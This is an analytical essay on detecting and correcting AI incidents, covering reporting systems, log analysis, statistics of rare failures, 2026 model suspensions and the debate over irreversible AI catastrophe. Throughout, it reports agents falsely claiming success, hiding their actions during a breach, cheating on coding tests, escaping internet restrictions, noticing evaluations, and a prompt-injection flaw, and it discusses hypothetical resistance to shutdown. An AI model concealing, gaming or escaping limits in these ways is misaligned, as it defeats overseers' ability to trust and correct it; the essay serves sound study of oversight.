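AI companies and their customers keep records that could be used in a similar way, such as refund claims and requests to restore a backup. Suppose the company behind the bookkeeping assistant that deleted a client's invoices normally restores 20 backups a month. Chance alone would rarely push the total above 30, so 40 would deserve investigation. But if the number of customers had doubled since that baseline was set, 40 would be normal. Stable baselines are hard to find in AI because both the models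 and the number of users change quickly. The company would also need someone who, like Sandy Ford, handles the requests personally and would notice a rise, but it may well have divided them among a dozen support staff or automated them.

### Harm spread thinly over many users

Suppose a chatbot gives slightly careless advice about household budgets, and the share of its users who miss a bill in a year rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent. With 10 million users, that is 10,000 more people with a missed bill. None of them can tell whether they would have missed it anyway. The effect is invisible in any single case and appears only when someone compares large groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst would need roughly

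n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000 people in each group

where *p* is the normal share and *d* is the difference. A large developer has enough users for this, but it doesn't know who missed a bill and probably hasn't thought of asking.

Reporting rules are also poorly suited to small harms spread across many people. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such harms from one model should count as one incident or many. If each case counts separately, none of the missed bills would come close to a threshold for serious harm.

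### Harm from several systems together

In the German fuel market, each station owner could see a pricing program that was working well, and each driver could see a price. Nobody could see the programs interact, except perhaps an authority that collected prices from every station. The evidence is also hard to connect because the relevant records belong to competitors.

Interaction between systems is easier to discover when the result is dramatic. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. The fall was obvious to investors, whatever they thought had caused it. But a slow rise in fuel prices has many possible explanations and may never prompt an investigation.

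A single system can pose a similar problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe a cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers gave Claude a series of apparently harmless tasks without telling it their purpose. Someone had to view the tasks together to recognise the attack. If the attackers had divided the work among three companies' models, no developer would have seen all the tasks. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the EU to create a confidential route for outsiders, such as researchers, to report such incidents. That seems sensible, since an outsider who studies a whole market may see more than any company in it.

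### Failures that look like normal work

Suppose a law firm asks an agent to check 40 contracts for a particular clause. The agent skips three and reports that all 40 are fine. The firm can see the result and would care about the mistake, but it has no reason to report anything because the work looks complete.

Software has trouble with such cases too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that an omission looks like ordinary text and tool use, so it barely changes the structure of a run. The paper cites a test in which five AI judges, each tried with five sets of instructions, had to spot agents that wrongly claimed success. No combination of judge and instructions achieved an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing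 would score 0.5.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 800 runs by research agents, found that many kinds of failure were not visible in the agent's final report. An agent might claim a result that its code did not produce, or describe a method it had never used. An investigator could find the contradiction in the code and logs, which a customer who received only the report would not have.

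### Systems that conceal what they did

A system that hides its actions corrupts the record everyone else relies on. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach experimented with hiding their actions, and models that recognise when they are being tested can have a similar effect.

Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial solution. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite evidence that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. They also note that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produces a model's answer.

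Better evidence may come from a record that the system cannot access, ideally one kept for another purpose. If a purchasing agent leaves a payment out of its log, the payment still appears on the bank statement. This works for actions that affect the outside world, but an agent that deliberately gives poor advice leaves no such trace, and someone would have to check the advice itself to find the problem.

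### How categories go out of date

Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would now place most incidents under "other", so an analyst could count them but would learn very little. Frequent revision, however, makes counts harder to compare across years. Suppose a database has 100 incidents under "cyberattack" in one year. Its editors then add a category for agents that escape their limits, and the next year's cyberattack count falls to 60. The new category may account for the entire fall.

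The early history of AIDS shows why both problems are hard to avoid. CDC's first definition covered Kaposi sarcoma in people under 60 and life-threatening infections in people with no known cause of a weakened immune system. Curran and Jaffe consider this strictness crucial for identifying the epidemic, because a looser definition would have mixed in unrelated illness. But it left out milder forms, such as persistently swollen lymph nodes, and doctors said the reported cases were only a small part of the problem. CDC changed the definition in 1985, 1987 and 1993, so anyone comparing counts across those years has to allow for the changes.

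Broad, fixed categories can also hide differences in cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and caused similar injuries. The vehicle braked unexpectedly in one and misread a stop sign in the other, but a simple classification would put both under vehicle collisions with the same technical cause.

A regulator can reduce these problems by keeping the original text of every report and recoding old reports whenever the categories change. Recoding 10,000 reports at ten minutes each would take one analyst about a year, so the regulator would probably recode only a sample. It could also track the share of reports filed under "other" and read those reports closely if the share rises. This takes little effort, but it works only if staff use "other" for events that don't fit, rather than forcing them into the nearest category.

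### Letting people report what seems odd

The simplest remedy is a free-text box, where a fire investigator can write "paperweight on windowsill". Someone then has to read the answers, which takes about as much time as recoding them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. NASA's follow-up calls to pilots address this problem but take even more of the analysts' time.

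Near-miss reporting gives analysts a chance to identify an unfamiliar cause before it does damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted near-miss reporting system. Most near misses do not lead to harm, so such a system will produce many false alarms. It also depends on staff recognising how close an event came to causing harm, which OpenAI's staff largely failed to do before the Hugging Face breach.

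A catch-all trigger goes further by covering anything unexpected that might matter. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage people from reporting, or overwhelm the system with poor reports. They would begin by requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leave other reporting voluntary. This would keep the number of reports manageable but, like SB 53, would let developers decide whether to report most strange events that have hurt nobody.

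One compromise would be to base the trigger on what staff do, for instance by requiring a report whenever they stop a run because they cannot explain an agent's behaviour. Nobody would have to classify the behaviour, and there could be no more reports than stopped runs. Some of the reported behaviour will turn out to be harmless, and a company could avoid reporting by letting strange runs continue, so a regulator would have to check for that.

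### Grouping similar reports automatically

Software can help connect cases, at least those that resemble a known incident. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tried this with 3,805 reports about 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors match each new report to an incident by hand. Several news reports used different words to describe one incident, in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital.

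Their program converts the title and text of each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each incident. It then ranks the incidents by how closely they match the report. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the reports and tested them on 475 others. The best model placed the correct incident among its top three 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent for a standard keyword method. With titles alone, the best model's score fell to 77.2 per cent.

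This could save editors a lot of time, since they would usually need to read three candidates instead of searching hundreds. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. If a report describes something new, the program will still rank the 815 old incidents, and a hurried editor may accept the top one. A low similarity score might warn the editor, but the study did not test that.

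The program compares each report with one incident at a time, so it does not look for clusters among new reports. Russo and colleagues also acknowledge that focusing on similar text may miss causes the text does not describe. The program would probably match twenty reports of fires started by paperweights to other house fires, especially if the reporters wrote mostly about the damage.

### Finding the cause in an agent's logs

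Ezell and colleagues propose a more detailed way to investigate individual incidents, based on three kinds of cause. System factors include the agent's training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include its tools and the web pages it reads. They use "cognitive errors" to mean failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

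They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. An investigator cannot tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the email's hidden command for its user's request, or recognised it as suspect and obeyed anyway. These faults would need different remedies. Finding out which one occurred would take the full logs, the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to the system.

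Companies may have deleted the records of a failure by the time anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. A failure that nobody recognised would not have been flagged, so its logs could be among the first deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for risky uses, such as agents that make purchases, even if no one has reported a problem. Users would lose some privacy as a result.

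Reading the logs is also slow, and AI cannot yet reliably replace a person in doing it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test in which a model reads the log of a failed task that several agents worked on, then names the agent and the step responsible. Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave the test to newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The table shows how often some of those models were right.

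| Model | Correct agent, short logs | Correct step, short logs | Correct agent, long logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The "long" logs average only 29 steps, far fewer than a serious investigation would involve. On these logs, Opus 5 usually identified the right agent but picked the wrong step almost two-thirds of the time. This is still much better than guessing, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 long logs. If so, the three-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would come from a single log.

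Some errors may not be the models' fault. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the same benchmark and found cases where it was unclear which step had caused the failure. In 14 such cases, the older GPT-4o matched the official answer 24 per cent of the time and GPT-5 matched it 7 per cent of the time. An analyst could use these tools to decide where to start reading, but should not assume their answer is correct.

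### Searching for anomalies

An active search does not have to wait for a report. The most direct method is to read complete records of agents' work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with about a hundred and letting the categories emerge from what they contain. This is laborious and unlikely to find anything rare. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance that it appears at all in 100 randomly chosen runs is

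1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that helps people choose which agent actions to read. It summarises each action, groups similar ones, and highlights those that are more common in one model, or on one set of tasks, than in the others. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions are a problem. The researchers tried the tool on three sets of coding tests in which some agents had cheated, and counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first clear case of cheating.

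| Test set | Using Hodoscope | Reading at random |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

The cheating on Commit0 was previously unknown. One model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent after the test's maintainers fixed the flaw. In the other two sets, the researchers rediscovered known problems.

The tool looks very efficient compared with random reading, but the researchers tested it on cheating they could already define when they measured it. Someone looking for an unknown failure doesn't know when to stop, and may spend days reading unusual actions that turn out to be harmless. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that many distinctive patterns are legitimate differences in strategy. Misbehavior also won't stand out if it is the same in every model, a weakness the tool shares with disproportionality analysis for medical devices.

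Human judgement still matters in these searches. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example of cheating, it described the action as routine. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report explaining what was wrong. Once a person has found a new failure, however, software can look for more examples. Descriptions from Hodoscope helped some weaker AI judges detect cheating.

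### Unknown causes and invisible effects

People can often limit the harm from a new cause because they can respond to its effects before they understand it. CDC did this with AIDS. In November 1982, it advised health workers to take precautions based on those for hepatitis B. By the end of that year, the pattern of cases strongly suggested an infection that spread through sex and blood. In March 1983, CDC and two other agencies issued wider advice on prevention, two months before French researchers described the virus. Curran and Jaffe judge that advice essentially correct in retrospect. If an AI model starts to behave badly, its developer can likewise withdraw it before anyone knows which part of its training was responsible.

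An invisible effect is much more dangerous, because nobody knows there is anything to respond to. HIV can infect people for years without making them ill. Later tests on samples from a group of about 7,000 gay men in San Francisco showed that 30 per cent already had the virus in 1981, when the first few in the group developed AIDS. If the rest of the country was similar, 200,000 to 300,000 gay men had the virus when CDC published its report on five patients. A better reporting form would not have found them, because neither they nor their doctors had anything to report. Finding them took a blood test, which became available about two years after the 1983 advice. To find AI failures with no visible effect, someone would have to measure outcomes before anyone complained, and people seldom measure a harm they do not already suspect.

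## Fast and irreversible harms

HIV had been spreading for years before doctors noticed AIDS, so even a perfect response would have started late. How much damage a late response allows depends on how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. Some AI failures could spread before any committee could meet, and researchers disagree about whether we could fail to recover from one.

### What a delay costs

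Someone has to detect a problem, decide what to do about it and carry out the correction. If these steps take D days in all, and the harm doubles every T days, then

D = detection + decision + correction

Growth during the delay = 2^(D/T)

The Australian government learned of its Medicare breach after 84 days. OpenAI itself did not know of it for about the first two months. That breach did not spread, but 84 days is a realistic delay to assume when considering harms that do spread.

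Suppose a faulty accounting agent is becoming popular, and the number of firms it harms doubles every four months. Over 84 days, that number grows by a factor of 2^(84/122), or about 1.6. The correction comes too late for the additional firms, but it still prevents most of the harm that would have followed.

Now suppose a malicious program doubles the number of computers it has infected every day. Starting from one computer, it would infect more than a billion in 30 days. Doubling for 84 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵, far more computers than exist, so the program would run out of targets weeks before anyone acted. An 84-day process is too slow to prevent this, however competent the people running it.

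| Doubling time | Growth over 84 days | Longest delay that keeps growth under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 17 days |
| 1 week | About 4,100 times | 23 hours |
| 1 day | Runs out of targets | 3.3 hours |
| 1 hour | Runs out of targets | 8 minutes |

Knowing which step takes longest helps when trying to speed up the response. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach in half the time, the delay would have been about 55 days, and the growth in the accounting example would have been about 1.4 times. With the ASR hip and the helicopter route in Washington, much of the delay came after the evidence was available, so better detection alone would not have removed that part.

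The formula does not apply to a harm that happens all at once. An agent that deletes a hospital's records in a minute does all its damage before anyone can respond, so only a barrier or backup already in place will help.

### Slow rules and fast incidents

If a hazard doubles every four months and legislators revise the rules once a year, the hazard grows eightfold between revisions. With quarterly revisions, it would grow about 1.7-fold. Legislators could make quarterly revisions possible by letting an agency change technical thresholds without a new law.

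Quarterly revision would not have helped Hugging Face, where the agents needed less than 13 hours. An incident that fast calls for someone on duty with the authority to stop the activity, or software that stops it automatically. OpenAI's new targets allow up to an hour between a worrying sign and a pause. In an hour, a harm that doubles daily grows by only 3 per cent, but one that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold.

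Participants in a NIST workshop also worried that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its incident-response guidance as a result, but has set no deadlines. Better emergency response would not fix the slower problem, because SB 53 would still not cover the Hugging Face breach, however quickly California could shut systems down.

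### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs without a catastrophe. If every run has the same chance *p* of causing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero.

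A ceiling of 3 failures in 1,000 runs may be good enough for an ordinary fault, which the developer can fix when it appears, but it gives very little reassurance about a catastrophe that need happen only once. If the rate were 3 in 1,000, the next 1,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one catastrophe.

Counting years instead of runs gives an even weaker result. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so the world has had about four years of widely used frontier models without a global catastrophe. The approximation fails for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53 per cent a year. Anyone who puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent, or one in a million, therefore has to get the figure from something other than this record, though the bound is no reason to think the risk is anywhere near 53 per cent. Anyone who checks the record will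 also find no catastrophe that killed everyone, however likely one was, because nobody would have survived to check.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, which they aren't when the model changes. A developer with a million clean runs of its old model and 1,000 of its new one can claim only an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the new one's failure rate, unless it can explain why the old runs still count. They probably count for something, because successive models share training methods and safeguards, but there is no agreed way to work out how much. The UK AI Security Institute relied on a judgement it had made about earlier models when it gave Mythos 5 internet access.

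The runs are also not always independent. Agents that can message each other may all go wrong together, as many did in the Hugging Face breach. If 10,000 runs fall into ten groups, and the runs in each group would either all succeed or all fail, *n* is 10 and the upper bound is 26 per cent.

Engineers have the same trouble with spacecraft. Yudkowsky (2026) gives the example of the Mars Observer probe in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA lost the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but neither reproduced eleven months in space with this particular valve.

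### When near misses can stand in for disasters

Near misses are more common than disasters, so analysts can learn from them sooner. Suppose 20 of every million runs end with an agent escaping its test network, and one escape in 50 reaches a system where the damage would be permanent. The rate of permanent damage is then

20 / 1,000,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 2.5 million runs

Confirming a rate that low would take about 7.5 million runs without a disaster. The escapes are frequent enough to measure within about a million runs, and the developer can tell fairly quickly whether a new safeguard reduces them.

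Analysts can use near misses to anticipate a disaster if both have the same cause and the analysts understand what separates them. The close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Washington met both conditions, because the same crossing paths produced the near misses and the collision, and the difference between them was a modest distance that radar could measure.

The last factor in the calculation usually has the least evidence behind it. In the FAA's assessment of the 737 MAX, that factor was an untested figure for how many crews would respond correctly. For AI, it may concern a step no system has taken, such as resisting a determined attempt by its developer to shut it down. A thousand escapes from test networks would give no direct evidence of how often such resistance would succeed.

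A more capable model may also be better both at escaping and at doing damage afterwards, in which case last year's "one in 50" is no longer valid. Near misses from a weak model can also mislead in the other direction. For example, GPT-5.5's clean score in the AI Security Institute's simulation mostly reflected how hard the attack looked. And if systems can hide their failures, the recorded near misses will come disproportionately from those that hide failures badly.

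### Who stopped what in 2026

A developer that hosts its own model can correct a failure by rolling back to an earlier version, limiting who may use the model, pausing training, or withdrawing the model. An authority can also order some of these steps.

Rollback is often the least disruptive choice, but it works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Restoring a backup can recover deleted files, but it can't make stolen files secret again. A repair can also make further repairs impossible. In Yudkowsky's account of the Viking 1 Mars lander, engineers sent a software update in 1982 to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates and NASA lost it. To guard against a similar loss of control over an AI agent, developers can keep the controls that stop it on a system it cannot reach or change.

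| Correction | Who decided | How fast | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US Commerce Department | Both offline by the next day | Export control law, on a disputed reading |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | Reportedly two White House offices | Before public release | A government request |
| Shutdown of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, 25 July | OpenAI | Five days after it learned of the breach | Its own |
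| Pause in some training, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Announced four weeks after it learned of the breach | Its own |
| Pause in work with tools by its most capable models, by 25 September | OpenAI | Within five days of a new incident | Its own |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | OpenAI | Before the planned October release | Its own |

Claude Fable 5 was a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice,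 so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that both were off.

The order reportedly came after another US company warned officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method that exposed minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

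The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce often sends private letters telling companies that a particular export needs a licence, for example when chips might go to a Chinese weapons programme. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

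On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions. It ended the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Access returned on 1 July, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

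The case is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model switched off within a day, though it does little to show that this one needed to be. The shutdown also cut off people who used the models for defence, reportedly including analysts at the National Security Agency. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that requires a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. That seems right, though the process needs an emergency route or it will be too slow for the cases that matter most.

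Two weeks after the order, the White House held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through what was formally a request. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites a staff memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview, with a general release perhaps two weeks later. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release.

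OpenAI's later pauses were its own decisions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says that until 28 August it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and that it had also paused similar training of its latest models for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was itself confident in its additional safeguards.

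A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out in October because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Cancelling a release is one of the easier corrections because no customer depends on the model yet. The series continued, and the AI Security Institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year.

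The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that he thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and it was still asking about the Hugging Face breach four months after OpenAI disclosed its role. A hazard that doubles every four months would have doubled in that time, although the Commission could presumably move faster in an emergency.

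### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot remotely update, restrict or turn off downloaded copies.

Recalling a hip implant leaves one fewer in use, but a recalled model can be duplicated from any copy that remains. If 10,000 people download a model and 99 per cent of them delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any of them can be used to make thousands more. The people who ignore the request are also likely to include those with the worst intentions. A court can make a public website take the file down, but this stops only new downloads from that site. The same problem arises when a model's weights are stolen rather than released.

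After a model's weights are published, cloud companies can still refuse to run it, and software makers can fix the kinds of flaws it is good at finding. A developer could also offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, to find common failures while it can still withdraw the model. By the rule of three, a trial period without failures gives only limited assurance about rare failures.

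### Is there a second attempt?

The governance methods borrowed from medicine, aviation and banking assume that people survive their mistakes and can use what they learn. People disagree sharply about whether this will remain true with AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe that it largely will. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues for resilience, meaning preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the decisive failure would allow no recovery. Yudkowsky wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal" in an earlier list of arguments on MIRI's website.

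Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Someone will build an AI capable of overpowering humanity.
2. If that AI has the wrong aims, people will be unable to stop it or try again.
3. It will differ from earlier systems in ways that matter, so the lessons of earlier failures may not be enough.
4. Nobody understands these systems well enough to make up for the missing experience.

If all four hold, the first attempt will probably fail, and nobody should make it until the science is much better.

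**An AI that can overpower humanity.** Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people to keep control. They think AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

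The incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers without anyone deciding to trust them with access, and staff had let the test continue after an alarm. But OpenAI eventually shut the research model down, and the damage was limited. An agent that can break into a company is also far less capable than one that can defeat every government. In a heading of his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and Yudkowsky and Soares fear such a discontinuity.

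Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, in secure infrastructure, financial controls and ordinary cybersecurity. These also help against human attackers, and an AI would have to defeat several of them. Yudkowsky accepts that safeguards improve the odds but denies that they create a second chance. He compares the problem to that of France before 1940, which had built the Maginot Line, reformed its army and planned for several kinds of invasion. These measures worked or failed together, and once the country had fallen it could not use what it had learned to try again.

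A reply to Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong points out that Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. Having one try makes failure more serious, but does not by itself make it likely. Another reply distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. People may have time for two missions to deflect an asteroid that is ten years away, but they may not have time for even one if it is six months away.

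**Lessons that may not carry over.** Much of the disagreement is about this premise. The replies quote three researchers who had objected to Yudkowsky's earlier writing. Paul Christiano expects ordinary trial and error to teach people a lot about aligning AI with its developers' intentions. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve. Joe Carlsmith notes that people can learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this, and that the dispute is about whether people will learn enough.

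This makes it a question of degree, which evidence could help answer. If a remedy developed for one model keeps working in much more capable ones, that would support Christiano's optimism. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's newer models hardly ever attempted the attack in the AI Security Institute's simulation, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Yudkowsky worries about the step to a model that could win, so even a long series of successes would leave some doubt.

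**Too little understanding.** Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI deception as only an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. Yudkowsky replies that NASA understood the physics of Mars Observer far better than anyone understands how a frontier model works, and still lost the probe. His example is a fair warning against overconfidence, but a few famous failures cannot show how often careful engineers fail.

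A review in Lawfare concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. But the lack of proof does not mean the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help establish whether it is. They also reject attempts to put a probability on it, because there is no suitable set of past cases to count.

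Both camps can support measures such as incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection, but they disagree about how many organisations should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting it to a few would be nearly impossible to enforce and would expose everyone to flaws in the same few models. They cautiously favour open releases, but want policymakers to be ready to change course. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, open releases increase the number of people who could make the fatal attempt, and changing course may come too late because nobody can recall the weights. If they are wrong, a worldwide halt would needlessly deny people the benefits of AI and concentrate power.

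### Between resilience and a halt

Several proposals would suit people who are unsure which side is right. One is a preset trigger that halts work automatically. Stock exchanges strengthened their triggers after the Flash Crash of 2010. American exchanges now generally suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7 per cent in a day. Because the threshold is set in advance, deciding to halt takes almost no time.

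An AI developer could similarly stop any test whose agents make an unexpected connection to an outside network. False alarms would limit how drastic the automatic response could be. With a million runs a day and one false alarm per 100,000 runs, the trigger would produce ten false alarms a day. Stopping ten runs would be a nuisance, but if each false alarm halted the whole company, someone would soon disable the trigger. A more sensible design would stop the affected run at once and halt everything only when several alarms coincide. A trigger also responds only to what its designers chose to measure, so it should cover broad signs of lost control as well as particular attacks.

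Staged release limits the number of people a new fault can reach. A developer might allow 1,000 uses, then 10,000, then 100,000, moving on each time if nothing has gone wrong. The rule of three shows a limit to this. If *n* uses were clean and the next stage has *k* times as many, the upper bound on the expected number of failures in that stage is

(3/n) × kn = 3k

If each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before, the bound is 30 failures at every stage, however many earlier uses passed without a failure. Doubling the number of uses instead lowers the bound only to 6. Staged release is therefore a sensible way to handle repairable failures but a poor defence against an irreversible one.

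When deployment requires approval, someone other than the developer decides whether to release a model. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government was considering how to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk. He opposed a broad slowdown, saying there was "no magical kill switch" that would also stop America's adversaries. His objection has some force against a national pause, which other countries might not join, but much less against refusing to release one model that has failed its tests or stopping one run that has gone wrong.

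An approval system also has to set the stage at which developers need approval. A regulator that examines models just before they go on sale would have been too late for the Hugging Face breach, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. To cover such a case, the system would have had to require the developer to get permission before giving the model tools and starting the test.
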